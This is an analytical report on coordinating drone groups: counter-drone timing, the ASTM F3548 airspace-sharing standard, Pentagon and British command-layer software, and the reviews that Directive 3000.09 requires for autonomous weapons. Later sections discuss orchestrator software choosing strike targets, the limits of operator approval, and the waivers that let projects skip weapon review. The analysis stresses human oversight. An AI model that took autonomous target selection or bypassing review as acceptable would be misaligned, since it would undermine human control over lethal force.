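Suppose the soldiers at Fort Hancock had seen twenty drones instead of one, flying as a loose group under decentralised control. If they had first detected the group two kilometres away, approaching at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), it would have reached them in 100 seconds. These numbers are invented but ordinary for small drones.

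Identification would be the first difficulty. With one drone, a call to CBP could have established who owned it. If CBP owned the group and one supervisor ran it, a call might work better than with twenty separate pilots, because the supervisor could confirm that all the drones were CBP's and order the whole group home. But the soldiers would have to know whom to call, and a one-minute call would take more than half of the time available. The line would also have to work. According to Duckworth's letter, officials discovered in May 2025 that a hotline between the control tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport and the Pentagon's helipad had not worked for years.

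If there is no operator to telephone, the soldiers can learn very little from silence, because a hostile group will not answer and neither will a friendly group that has lost contact with its supervisor but is still searching. Shooting down one drone could make matters worse. The others may change course to cover its part of the ground, as the army's search drones did beside the road, and on a screen, several drones turning at once could easily look like an attack.

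The soldiers could judge each of the twenty drones separately or treat the group as one object. Suppose each judgement has a 95 per cent chance of being right. If they make twenty independent judgements, they have only a 36 per cent chance of getting them all right. If they make a single judgement for the whole group, they have a 95 per cent chance of being right about every drone and a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about all twenty. They would misjudge an average of one drone either way, but with a single judgement the mistakes would all happen at once.

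A crew judging twenty drones separately in 100 seconds has five seconds for each. In August and September, the soldiers on the border destroyed about one drone a day. Homeland Security counted 148 drones a day, but they were spread along the whole southern border, so a single crew would rarely have had to deal with many at once.

The laser would also need time to destroy each drone and move to the next. If that took ten seconds, it could stop ten of the twenty drones before the rest arrived. If it took five, it could just stop all twenty, but only if the soldiers began firing immediately, without first checking whose drones they were. Neither figure comes from a test. The eight seconds at White Sands were the longest exposure of an airliner's fuselage, not the time needed to disable a small plastic drone.

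If a group of drones approached from several directions near an airport, the laser would also have to point at many parts of the sky in quick succession, and each new direction is another chance that an aircraft will be behind the target. The automatic shutdown should protect the aircraft, as it did at White Sands. But every pause lets the drones come closer, so a crew under attack would have a strong reason to look for a way to override the shutdown.

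Closing the airspace would be too slow a response to a group of drones that appears without warning. The controllers at El Paso had at least 30 minutes' notice of the ban, while a drone flying at 20 metres per second could cross the closed area's ten-mile radius in about 13 minutes. A closure can make room for a scheduled laser test, but to respond to an unexpected group, the FAA and the military would need to have agreed already which aircraft to divert and who gives the order.

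VanHerck would rather start with electronic equipment than lasers, taking over a drone's radio link and landing it safely. He says that more than 80 per cent of the drones encountered around the world are commercial models that this approach can bring down. It suits busy civilian airspace better than a laser because a mistake need not destroy the drone. Swarms are harder to stop this way, since there may be no pilot's link to take over. Jamming the messages between the drones might only split the swarm into groups that keep flying on different plans.

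Much of this would be avoidable if the drones were friendly. CBP could tell the soldiers the area and times of the search beforehand, as operators do with a civil flight registry, and program the drones to stay in that area. The soldiers would then hold their fire there. An unknown group is harder to deal with, because someone has to decide in advance whether a single order to fire may cover the whole group. Such an order would save the soldiers most of their 100 seconds. But if they had given one at Fort Hancock, CBP could have lost twenty drones because the same telephone call was not made.

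## How civil drone operators share airspace without a central controller

Before every flight, the computers of delivery companies near Dallas automatically exchange plans for which airspace each company will use and when, and no air traffic controller approves the result. This exchange serves the same purpose as the telephone call that nobody made at Fort Hancock. Each drone flies its own planned route, so the drones are not a swarm. But the planning is decentralised, because competing companies agree on who goes where without any of them being in charge.

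The Dallas companies follow F3548, a 2021 standard from the international standards organisation ASTM. Its full title is *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*, where UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system.

### From a flight plan to an approval

Under the standard, operators work through service providers, whose software plans and registers flights. An approval takes five steps.

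1. The operator describes the flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with an outline, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. The blocks include a margin for wind, navigation errors and late departures.
2. The provider asks a shared index, called the discovery service, which other providers have plans nearby. The index holds each plan's approximate location, its provider's contact details and a version number that changes with every edit.
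3. The provider gets the full details directly from the other providers and compares them with its own plan.
4. If nothing clashes, the provider submits the new plan to the index, along with the current version number of every plan nearby. If a number is missing or out of date, the index rejects the submission.
5. The other providers in the area receive notice of the new plan. Its own provider marks it as active when the flight begins and deletes it when the flight ends.

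The fourth step prevents two providers from approving conflicting flights at the same moment. The first submission to arrive changes the record, so the later one no longer has a complete set of version numbers and its provider has to check again. InterUSS, an open-source project that maintains a version of the index, runs automated tests of this. In one, software submits a plan that overlaps an existing one without including the existing plan's version number, and the index has to refuse it and list the overlapping plans.

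The index does not hold flight details, so it cannot compare flights. It checks only that a provider has the latest version of every nearby plan, and the other providers have to trust that provider to compare the plans honestly. A provider with faulty software could pass this check and still approve a clash. *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) proposes replacing the index with a log that competing providers could all verify. That would help investigators trace a bad approval, but someone would still have to check whether the flight paths conflict.

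The regulator decides which kinds of flight have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the flight planned first takes precedence. Nobody directs the traffic, although the system has a central record and set of rules.

Drones that bid for search sectors keep working when communications break. But under F3548, a flight does not start until it has completed the checks, and if a provider's system fails, its customers cannot activate their plans. Several synchronised copies of the index run at once, so losing one need not stop everyone. A delivery company can reasonably keep its drones on the ground when the system fails, but an army under attack would find that much harder to accept.

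### Two flights over one street

Suppose a delivery company and a building inspector want to fly drones over the same street on the same morning, and the delivery company files its flight plan first.

| | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60–90 m | 10:00–10:10 |
| Inspection, as requested | 80–120 m | 10:05–10:20 |
| Overlap | 80–90 m | 10:05–10:10 |

The inspector can start at 10:10, or keep the original times and stay above 90 metres. A floor of exactly 90 metres would still conflict, because ASTM treats two blocks as intersecting in space if they share a single point. The inspector could also split the flight into two blocks, one from 91 to 120 metres until 10:10 and another from 80 to 120 metres after that. The inspector would then lose access to only the lowest 11 metres for five minutes.

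Suppose both operators file at almost the same moment. Each provider checks the index for nearby plans and finds none. The delivery plan enters the index a second before the inspection plan arrives. The inspection plan lacks the delivery plan's version number, because that plan was not in the index when the inspector's provider checked. The index therefore rejects the inspection plan, which prevents both flights from getting approval for the same ten metres of air. The inspector's provider then fetches the details of the delivery, and the inspector has the choices described above.

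Editing a plan requires the same check. If the delivery company wanted to raise its ceiling to 95 metres, its provider would need the inspection's version number and would find that the inspector had already taken the airspace above 91 metres. Having filed the original plan first gives the delivery company no claim to the extra five metres.

### An unregistered group in the same air

Suppose a group of search drones crosses the street at 85 metres at 10:07, and their operator does not use the system. The drones have spread out after one failed, like the army's drones beside the road.

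The second step fails. When the delivery company's provider asked which plans were nearby, the index could not list the group because nobody had filed a plan for it. The remaining steps worked correctly, with current version numbers and two valid approvals, but they relied on an incomplete list, so the delivery drone may now be at the same height as several others. ASTM states that its standard does not address drones that are not taking part.

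Even small gaps in participation greatly reduce the safety benefit of planning flights this way. ASTM estimates that it makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones leave their plans. If 90 per cent of drones take part and all drones mix at random, both drones have filed plans in only 81 per cent of encounters. Even if the system prevented every collision in those encounters, 19 per cent of the original risk would remain, about a fivefold improvement. A hundredfold improvement would require about 99.5 per cent of drones to take part. Real traffic does not mix at random, and an army unit that makes up a tiny share of a city's flights over a year could be most of the traffic over one road on one morning.

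Registering the group would help, but its operator would have to choose between filing a separate route for each drone and filing one large block of airspace for the whole group. Separate routes for twenty drones would make the best use of the airspace, but if one drone failed, the other nineteen would all need new plans within seconds. ASTM allows a plan that covers an area without giving a flight path, so drones in a block could rearrange themselves without telling anyone. However, other users would lose the whole block, including the parts with no drones in them.

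If the group left its block of airspace, its provider would add another block covering where the drones might go. The provider would not need approval, because the purpose is to report what is happening. Nearby providers would receive a warning and could ask for the drones' positions. If the group did not return within a set time, its status would change to one it could leave only by ending the flight. If the police had also used the system, the officer on the road would have had some warning.

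But the standard is meant for places where operators can reach both their provider and their drones, with only limited gaps in contact. A group designed to work through jamming might leave its block while unable to report it. The standard partly allows for this, because a provider that receives no position reports for long enough can treat the flight as off its plan. The provider must then mark out all the airspace the silent drones might reach, which could be most of a town if the group is fast.

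### How quickly plans can change

Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, tested what happens when many plans change at once. He simulated two providers with 40 flights planned over one city. An official then restricted part of the airspace, as police might for a VIP's visit, so all 40 flights needed new plans. At the same time, a drone already in the air went outside its plan. It had 60 seconds to return to an approved plan before its operator had to declare a contingency and possibly end the flight early.

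Each time the index accepted a plan, any provider still checking a nearby plan had an out-of-date record and had to start again, up to five times. When the 40 plans came in over 30 seconds, 95 per cent of checks finished within about 30 seconds. The drone in the air could therefore spend half of its minute waiting for a check, leaving the other half to work out a new route, get the operator's agreement and send the route to the drone.

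Jessen tested one invented scenario on his own version of the software, which did not try to negotiate or find another route, so the 30 seconds is not a forecast for Dallas. The underlying problem is harder to dismiss because it comes from the version numbers. The rule that prevents conflicting approvals also makes providers repeat their work, and they repeat it more often when plans change quickly, as they do when a group of drones reorganises itself in flight. Nineteen new routes in ten seconds would be a faster rate than he tested, though over a shorter period.

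He also found that first come, first served favours whoever has the faster connection to the index. Attempts to file one flight failed every time under normal conditions and began to succeed only when he slowed the other provider's connection. ASTM's standard sets no fairness requirements, although it makes providers log data that could inform future ones. A police team filing from a van on a mobile connection could lose out to a delivery company with a computer near the index, unless the regulator gave police flights priority.

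Engineers are working to make the index faster. An InterUSS workshop covered load testing and a new way for copies of the index to agree, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. Jessen suggests giving priority to drones that have to replan in flight.

### Avoiding collisions in flight

*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes three layers of protection. The first is advance planning. In the second, drones or ground systems keep aircraft apart over the next few seconds or minutes. In the third, each drone avoids whatever is in front of it as a last resort. F3548 covers only the planning. Remote ID and ADS-B, which drones and aircraft already broadcast, do not fill the gap because they were designed to show what is flying and where, not what it is about to do.

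Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads a Cornell University project on drone traffic, told NASA that coordination in flight is the "missing piece". She compares it to driving, where people use road rules and traffic lights to resolve conflicts on the way instead of agreeing a route with every other motorist before leaving home. Her team tests the idea in a simulated city because it cannot fly a hundred drones at once. For a group of drones that changes its plans in flight, her approach would work much better than filing plans in advance, but only if the group followed the same traffic rules as everyone else.

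Others want to bring back something closer to a central controller. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* describes a company developing a "digital air traffic controller" for conflicts in flight. Daleo's *Next-Generation Traffic Control in the National Airspace System* (2026) reports that experts want an automated control system just for drones, because the current American and European arrangements struggle with large numbers of drones and with conflicts in real time. Such a system could resolve Jessen's burst of 40 plans in one calculation instead of letting two providers keep interrupting each other. It would also be a single point of failure, and because it would need data from every aircraft, it would fail, as the index does, when a group did not report its position.

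### Deliveries near Dallas

The best operational evidence comes from the Dallas–Fort Worth area, where the FAA is evaluating the system in daily use. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, says that it and two other firms made the first operational flights in shared US airspace with this kind of traffic management in June 2024. By January 2026, 17 providers and operators belonged to the scheme, according to DroneLife, a trade news site. Wing and its rival Flytrex now serve overlapping neighbourhoods every day, and in January and February they made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace around the towns of Little Elm and Wylie. In June the two companies said the system was handling thousands of flights a month with no airspace conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace.

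This is an achievement for companies that compete for the same customers, though they supplied the figures themselves. If none of the 8,000 flights had a conflict, the true rate is probably below one in about 2,700, by the same arithmetic that applies to testing swarms. ASTM's standard defines a conflict as an overlap between two filed plans. If the companies use that definition, a count of zero would show that the software prevents overlaps as designed, but not how often two drones came close because one had left its plan.

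The traffic was also light. Spread evenly over two months, two towns and twelve-hour days, 8,000 deliveries come to fewer than six an hour in each town. Real deliveries bunch around mealtimes, but even a busy evening would bring far fewer than 40 new plans in 30 seconds. The Dallas flights show that competing operators can share airspace this way when all of them have agreed to and their plans rarely change. They provide little evidence about crowded airspace or drones that reorganise themselves.

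There is not yet comparable public evidence about the system from Europe, where the clearest sign of its adoption is its place in the design of Switzerland's drone traffic system. The Linux Foundation, which hosts InterUSS, quotes the Swiss civil aviation office as calling the discovery service a "key element" of that design.

### Part 108 and U-space

American companies have needed individual exemptions to fly drones routinely beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, published on 7 August 2025, would replace these with general standards and would also cover the traffic management services that support such flights. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and that the law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December. It had still not been issued in early December. Pete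 Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, said that the department had taken its time to avoid tying operators to one technology, and that the final rule would closely resemble the proposal (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

The most disputed part of the proposed rule is right of way between drones and crewed aircraft. More than half of the first round of comments dealt with right of way, according to AVweb, and the FAA reopened the consultation until 11 February 2026 to hear more. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless it was broadcasting its position. The proposal makes exceptions for crewed aircraft that are taking off or landing, in the busy airspace around larger airports, or over the most densely populated areas. A helicopter pilot who turned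 off the transmitter to avoid attention would have to give way to a delivery drone, unless the final rule makes an exception.

The European Union's equivalent, U-space, is already law under Implementing Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023 but only in areas that a national government has designated. There, an operator needs an authorisation from a certified provider before each flight. Providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive, so U-space shares the weakness that Jessen found in the American design.

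Where a U-space area lies inside airspace that air traffic controllers manage, the controllers can take back part of it at short notice, for example to let a crewed aircraft through. They temporarily move the area's sides or ceiling and notify the drone service providers, which then change or withdraw any existing authorisations that no longer fit the new limits. European lawyers call this dynamic airspace reconfiguration. It lets controllers keep drones out of part of the area without directing any drone themselves.

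F3548 has a looser equivalent, called a constraint. An authorised body publishes a block of airspace, and providers whose customers have plans there receive a warning. The operator is responsible for complying with the constraint. Both methods are faster and more precise than closing the airspace over a whole city, but they can cause the kind of rush that Jessen simulated, because every flight in the block needs a new plan at once.

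### Police, military flights and secrecy

ASTM leaves the decision about who takes part to each region's regulator or to voluntary agreement. In Dallas, operators and providers signed a letter of intent, according to slides from the FAA. The letter does not commit a police force or an army base that never signed it. The EU's basic aviation regulation excludes aircraft doing military, police, customs, firefighting or search and rescue work for a government. Governments can choose to apply the regulation's drone rules to some of this work, and where appropriate they must keep the excluded aircraft safely separated from others. Police or rescue drones that request a U-space authorisation can take priority over ordinary flights.

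The main objection to including them is the need for secrecy. A filed plan shows where a drone will be and when, and any provider with a plan nearby can obtain the details. Some of those providers are small companies whose networks may be easier to break into than an army's. Even if a plan leaves out the purpose of the flight, people can sometimes work it out. For example, if a block of air over a farmhouse is reserved an hour before a police raid, the people inside could guess that the police are coming.

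However, in the existing design, a block of airspace does not reveal a drone's route, speed or sensors, and the index stores only a rough location. Government users could also reserve space in several ways that reveal less.

| Method | What other users learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| File one large block | A drone may be somewhere inside | Takes far more airspace than the mission needs |
| Have the aviation authority publish a restriction | The area is closed, but not for whom | Forces every flight inside to replan |
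| Reserve the same block every day, used or not | Nothing about any particular day | Wastes airspace when nothing is flying |
| Watch civil plans without filing any | No mission details | Two users who both do this cannot see each other |

Hiding a mission in a large block ties up far more airspace than the mission needs. Suppose a search needs a square kilometre for 20 minutes, and the planner reserves an area three kilometres on each side for two hours. The reservation covers nine times the area for six times as long, so it takes up 54 times as much airspace, measured as area multiplied by time. That may be acceptable over farmland at night, but around Little Elm it could stop deliveries for the evening.

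The standard lets a provider subscribe to notices about an area where it has no flights, so the most attractive option for a secretive user is to watch without filing. The army could then keep its drones away from civil ones without publishing its own flights. Other providers would see its subscription, because they need to know where to send the notices, but subscribing to a whole region would hide which part of it mattered. If the police did the same, the army and the police would both see every delivery drone but not each other's drones, which is close to what happened at Fort Hancock.

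The objection is therefore strong for a raid or covert surveillance, where even a vague reservation could give the mission away. It is much weaker for training, patrols and searches for missing people, which depend little on surprise. The army unit in the opening example had no obvious reason to hide. It could have filed a block of airspace with a margin on the side facing the town, and the police could have filed one for the road.

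The design would let government forces run a second, closed index for the missions that do need hiding, and pass only broad restrictions to the civil one. An army and a police force would have to agree who runs the closed index, who may read it and whose flight gives way, and within government there is often no regulator to decide that for them. The technology is probably not the obstacle. The Jerusalem Post's *New Airwayz–Tenna collaboration lets operators see threats before drones takeoff* reports that Airwayz, an Israeli company, already lists both its country's armed forces and the Port of Rotterdam as users of its airspace platform, though it does not claim that they exchange plans.

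## American and British attempts to let one operator command many machines

A commander can order every unit in a single armed force to use the same software, but nobody can give that order to an army, a police force and a delivery company together. The Pentagon and the British Army are both looking for a command layer, software that turns one operator's instruction into tasks for many machines, often from different makers. They want one person to direct the group while the machines still work out the details themselves. So far both have announced much more about their plans and funding than about how well the software works.

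### From Replicator to the orchestrator competition

Late in 2025 the Pentagon replaced Replicator, the programme behind that year's drone-boat trials, with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. DAWG started with about $225 million. The Pentagon has asked Congress to give DAWG about $54 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much.

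In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), DAWG's director told the Senate that the group had shortened development times and provided "much needed deconfliction across our Services". He gave no figures or examples. He was discussing procurement, so by "deconfliction" he probably meant stopping the services from duplicating each other's purchases, not keeping their drones apart in the air.

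DAWG's main attempt at a command layer is a competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which it opened with the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit on 13 January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) lists awards of up to $100 million. Companies had twelve days to enter, which favoured those that already had a product. Entrants work through increasingly difficult "sprints" and are eliminated if they fail one. The winners can go straight to contracts for wider use. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators run live tests and consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload and works with different machines.

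On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which closely follows the official statement, names no companies and gives no figures for machines, operators or failures. The Pentagon promises to publish results when the competition ends. The announcement shows that the work is continuing, but not that one person has successfully commanded a large mixed fleet.

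On 29 June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed DAWG and the counter-drone task force that helped run the White Sands laser tests under a single manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives this manager control of work on swarming software and the power to set common technical standards and safety certification, and to stop the fielding of any system as far as the law allows.

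Those powers do not cover the Pentagon's largest existing procurement programmes, the Navy's medium-sized drone vessel or the bigger classes of drone. They also do not cover the use of forces in operations. For example, the manager can decide what data format the army's search drones use, but not whether they may fly beside a public road.

In September Hegseth proposed a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone work together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Trump can create the command himself, but its special budget and buying powers may need a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous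 Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower buying powers. In December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in the House. Congress had not yet settled the 2027 defence budget, so the $54 billion remained a request.

The Pentagon has published clearer figures for deliveries, but these don't show whether the machines can work together. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that US forces in the Middle East received more than 25,000 systems in 2026, for about $782 million. About 24,000 were counter-drone systems, about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were sea drones.

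The case for a command layer depends heavily on staffing. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and the scholar Isaac Flanagan point out that keeping one Predator drone patrol in the air took nearly 150 people. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* cites their warning that the military will waste much of the $54 billion if it spends the money before working out how to buy, use and maintain the machines. An orchestrator, like Swarmer's software, could reduce the number of pilots but not the support crew.

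### How one instruction becomes many tasks

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG when the competition opened, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. For example, an operator with four drones, two boats and a ground robot might tell the software to find the drifting launch before six o'clock, stay out of the harbour, and keep one boat near the ferry route. A typical design would handle this in five steps.

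1. The operator speaks or types the goal and its limits.
2. The software converts them into terms that a machine can check, such as a deadline, a list of sectors and a line around the harbour.
3. It matches types of work to types of machine, giving the open water to the drones, the shallows to a boat and the beach to the ground robot.
4. The operator looks at the plan on a map and approves or corrects it.
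5. The drones settle among themselves which one searches which sector, perhaps by an auction, and reassign the sectors if one of them drops out.

In some products, the orchestrator may carry out the fifth step itself and send each drone a finished route. The group would then have a central controller and would not be a swarm. The operator might not notice the difference until the orchestrator failed.

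The second step is probably the riskiest. "Stay out of the harbour" could mean the water inside the breakwater or the whole approach used by ships. A human crew would know the local meaning or ask, but the software has to draw a boundary, and if it draws the wrong one, it sends the mistake to all seven machines. Plain language makes an order easier to give but no more precise, so the operator needs to see the boundary before launch, with distances marked.

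Donovan also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Testers could check this by pausing an exercise, hiding the screen and asking the operator where each machine is and what it will do next. An orchestrator might reduce the operator's workload but do badly on this test, because an operator with little to do may stop paying attention.

The operator has several chances to intervene, but each depends on something else working.

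| When | What the operator can do | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Correct the plan, move a boundary, leave a machine out | The display does not show how the software understood the order |
| During the mission | Change the goal, recall the group, take over one machine | Some machines are out of radio contact |
| Before a strike, if the design requires approval | Approve or refuse the target | Too many requests arrive at once |
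| After the link is lost | Nothing until contact returns | The machines have only the rules they carried at launch |

Approving every strike limits how many machines one person can command. If each of twenty machines sends one request every ten minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge it, judging them all takes the full ten minutes. With forty machines, the operator would have to leave half the requests unanswered or spend only 15 seconds on each. Software could sort the requests by urgency, but it would then influence which decisions the operator had time to make.

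### What the machines do when the link fails

If the operator loses contact with the whole group but the machines can still communicate with each other, they can keep dividing up the search under their last order. Losing contact with only some of them is harder to manage, because the orchestrator has to decide whether to reassign a missing machine's task. Drones B and C had the same problem when A went silent.

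Machines from different makers may react differently when they lose their link, a problem that a group from one maker may not have. The boats might stop, the drones might fly home and the ground robot might carry on. Each response makes sense for that machine, but a boat stopped on the ferry route is an obstacle, and the returning drones may cross airspace that the operator has just given to a rescue helicopter. Jammed drones in Ukraine also react in different ways. A command layer should therefore record how each machine behaves after losing contact, as well as how to send it orders.

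Designers could also make orders expire. A drone might, for example, stop searching and fly home if it has not heard from the operator for ten minutes. At 20 metres per second, it could fly 12 kilometres on an order the operator had already withdrawn. Cutting the limit to two minutes reduces this to 2.4 kilometres, but an enemy could then end the mission by jamming the radio for two minutes. As a compromise, permission to attack could expire much sooner than permission to search. The group would keep some of its resistance to jamming and have less time to act on an outdated decision to strike.

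### Eight drones in the British trial

Britain has tested its command software on a small scale. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran the first phase of its Software Defined Swarms project with the British Army and two industry teams. One system came from BlueBear, owned by the Swedish defence company Saab, and the other from the Disruptor Group, a consortium of British companies led by Applied Intuition. The Army compared how well the systems completed typical battlefield tasks, such as gathering intelligence.

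Soldiers now have the resulting test equipment and have spent eight weeks experimenting with eight aircraft. The trial is more persuasive than a company's demonstration of its own product because the intended users flew the drones for weeks and could compare two solutions. Dstl did not say which solution did better, how many tasks either completed, how often the operator had to step in or what the aircraft did when they lost contact. The Army presumably has at least some of this information, and it plans further trials in 2026 and 2027 to help it decide what to buy.

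Aircraft can be called a "swarm" whether they divide the work among themselves or a central computer plans every route. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, who heads military capability plans at Army Headquarters, describes true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups". That description concerns how a person gives the group orders, so it would fit either arrangement.

The project builds on joint work under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. An AUKUS experiment in June 2026 used up to six drones, no more than the British trial. Groups of this size are useful for finding software faults and are affordable to fly repeatedly. But eight aircraft have only 28 pairs that might interfere with each other, while a hundred have 4,950. A single operator can also watch eight aircraft individually when the software makes a mistake, which would be impossible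 with a hundred.

### Whether everyone should use the same command software

CSIS makes the most detailed case for a common software layer. Manufacturers supply their own command software, such as Anduril's Lattice or AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND, and CSIS says that each handles only that company's drones. This slightly overstates the limit, because the Navy put one company's software on another's boats in its trials, though the accidents give little reason to think the arrangement worked smoothly.

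The armed services add to the problem by building separate systems. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting program, as the basis for connecting its forces. According to CSIS, the Navy, Air Force, Army and Marine Corps are still building their own versions on top of it or alongside it. Maven does not plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones.

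CSIS wants a common layer that the military owns and that works with any approved machine. An Army reconnaissance drone could then find a target for a Navy attack drone that was closer to it. The layer would also reduce testing, because six makers would need only six connections to it instead of fifteen to one another.

CSIS's main example is DELTA, which helps Ukraine manage around 400 types of drone. DELTA began as a volunteer project and grew as front-line units asked for more functions. CSIS contrasts this with the Pentagon's habit of starting with a grand design and spending years getting users to adopt it. The comparison is a good argument for building the software with operators, which the orchestrator competition also tries to do. It is less conclusive about coordination, because Ukrainian units still lose drones to friendly jamming.

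If every drone depends on the same orchestrator software, a fault, a cyberattack or a bad update could affect all of them at once. The damage would depend mostly on who plans the drones' movements in the fifth step of the harbour search. If the orchestrator plans every movement, its failure stops the search or leaves the drones repeating old instructions. If the drones work out the details themselves, they can finish the search without it, but the operator cannot redirect them while it is down. Running a second copy of the orchestrator elsewhere would help if a computer broke, but not if both copies had the same software error.

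Defense One describes a DARPA project, Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence, which aims to have robots form teams and carry out complex missions by communicating directly and relying less on a central layer. DARPA was still asking industry for ideas, so the project has no results yet. Its design is an alternative to an orchestrator but could also complement one, since somebody still has to give the team its goal and set its limits.

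Dependence on one supplier is a separate danger. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It orders national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This should make a deliberate shutdown less likely, but it helps less if the supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or takes six months to fix a fault, because the government may own the software without employing anyone who can repair it.

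Open standards and several suppliers would reduce that dependence. The Pentagon expects to make more than one award in its competition, and the manager for unmanned systems can require every product to use the same interfaces. But two orchestrators could use the same interfaces and still interpret "stay out of the harbour" differently. The Pentagon would need to give competing products the same orders and compare the boundaries they set.

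CSIS makes a strong case that a common layer would remedy fragmentation within the armed forces, especially if the drones can continue for a limited time without it. The layer would do little for the police officer on the road, who would not have access to it. An orchestrator could help the officer by filing the group's boundary with the civil traffic system, because it has already converted the operator's limits into a block of airspace and a time. That would require an agreement with the civil authorities, which none of the American and British announcements mentions.

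### The review that Directive 3000.09 requires

Before the US military can use an orchestrator to direct weapons that choose their own targets, it has to consider Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued this policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

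The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* generally requires senior approval for such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group set up in 2023 supports the reviewers.

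Several kinds of system do not need this review:

- Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous.
- Supervised systems that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery shooting down missiles over a base would normally fit this description.
- Supervised systems that defend deployed drones against objects in the same way.
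- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers.

The directive does not cover unarmed drones or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that other rules apply to cyber systems (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023)).

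The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, calls this a significant loophole kept from the 2012 version. The public record gives this view some support. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, so either no project had met the conditions or officials had granted waivers to those that did. The process may have been used since then, as later reviews could be secret.

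The reorganisation of June 2026 may have made the review less independent. Three of the four reviewers also sit on the board that guides the manager for unmanned systems, who sets the safety certification standards. The deputy secretary, who can grant the waiver, chairs that board and is the manager's boss. These officials will be judging projects that they are also responsible for delivering quickly, and Hegseth told the department that "speed of execution is paramount". This does not prove that anyone will approve an unsafe weapon, and these officials may be the people best able to stop one.

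The text itself appears not to have changed since 2023. In the June memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No update had been widely reported by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

### Whether approval of one weapon covers a mixed group

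Suppose reviewers have approved a type of attack drone that finds and strikes radar vehicles inside an area chosen by an operator. The Army then flies several of them with an unarmed scout drone and an orchestrator that assigns the scout's sightings to attack drones. The attack drones are unchanged and the scout does not need a review, but the group may choose targets in a way that the reviewers never examined.

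The directive deals most directly with changes to an approved weapon. The Department of Defense requires a new review of the weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to fall outside the original approval. This rule could plausibly cover some mixed groups, but officials must decide what counts as a substantial difference.

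| How the group works | Would it need a new review? |
|---|---|
| Approved attack drones fly together, each choosing targets exactly as before | Probably not |
| The scout reports sightings and an operator chooses every target | Probably not, since the operator makes the selection |
| The orchestrator chooses targets from the scout's reports without asking | Probably yes, because the method of selection is new |
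| The orchestrator only plans routes, but sends attack drones to a new kind of area | Probably yes, if the new area is substantially different |

Even the case in the first row could be dangerous. Two approved drones might avoid each other and send one over a boundary, just as the Navy's towed boat followed a sensible rule in the wrong situation. The directive might not require a new senior review, so the Army would have to find the problem in ordinary testing.

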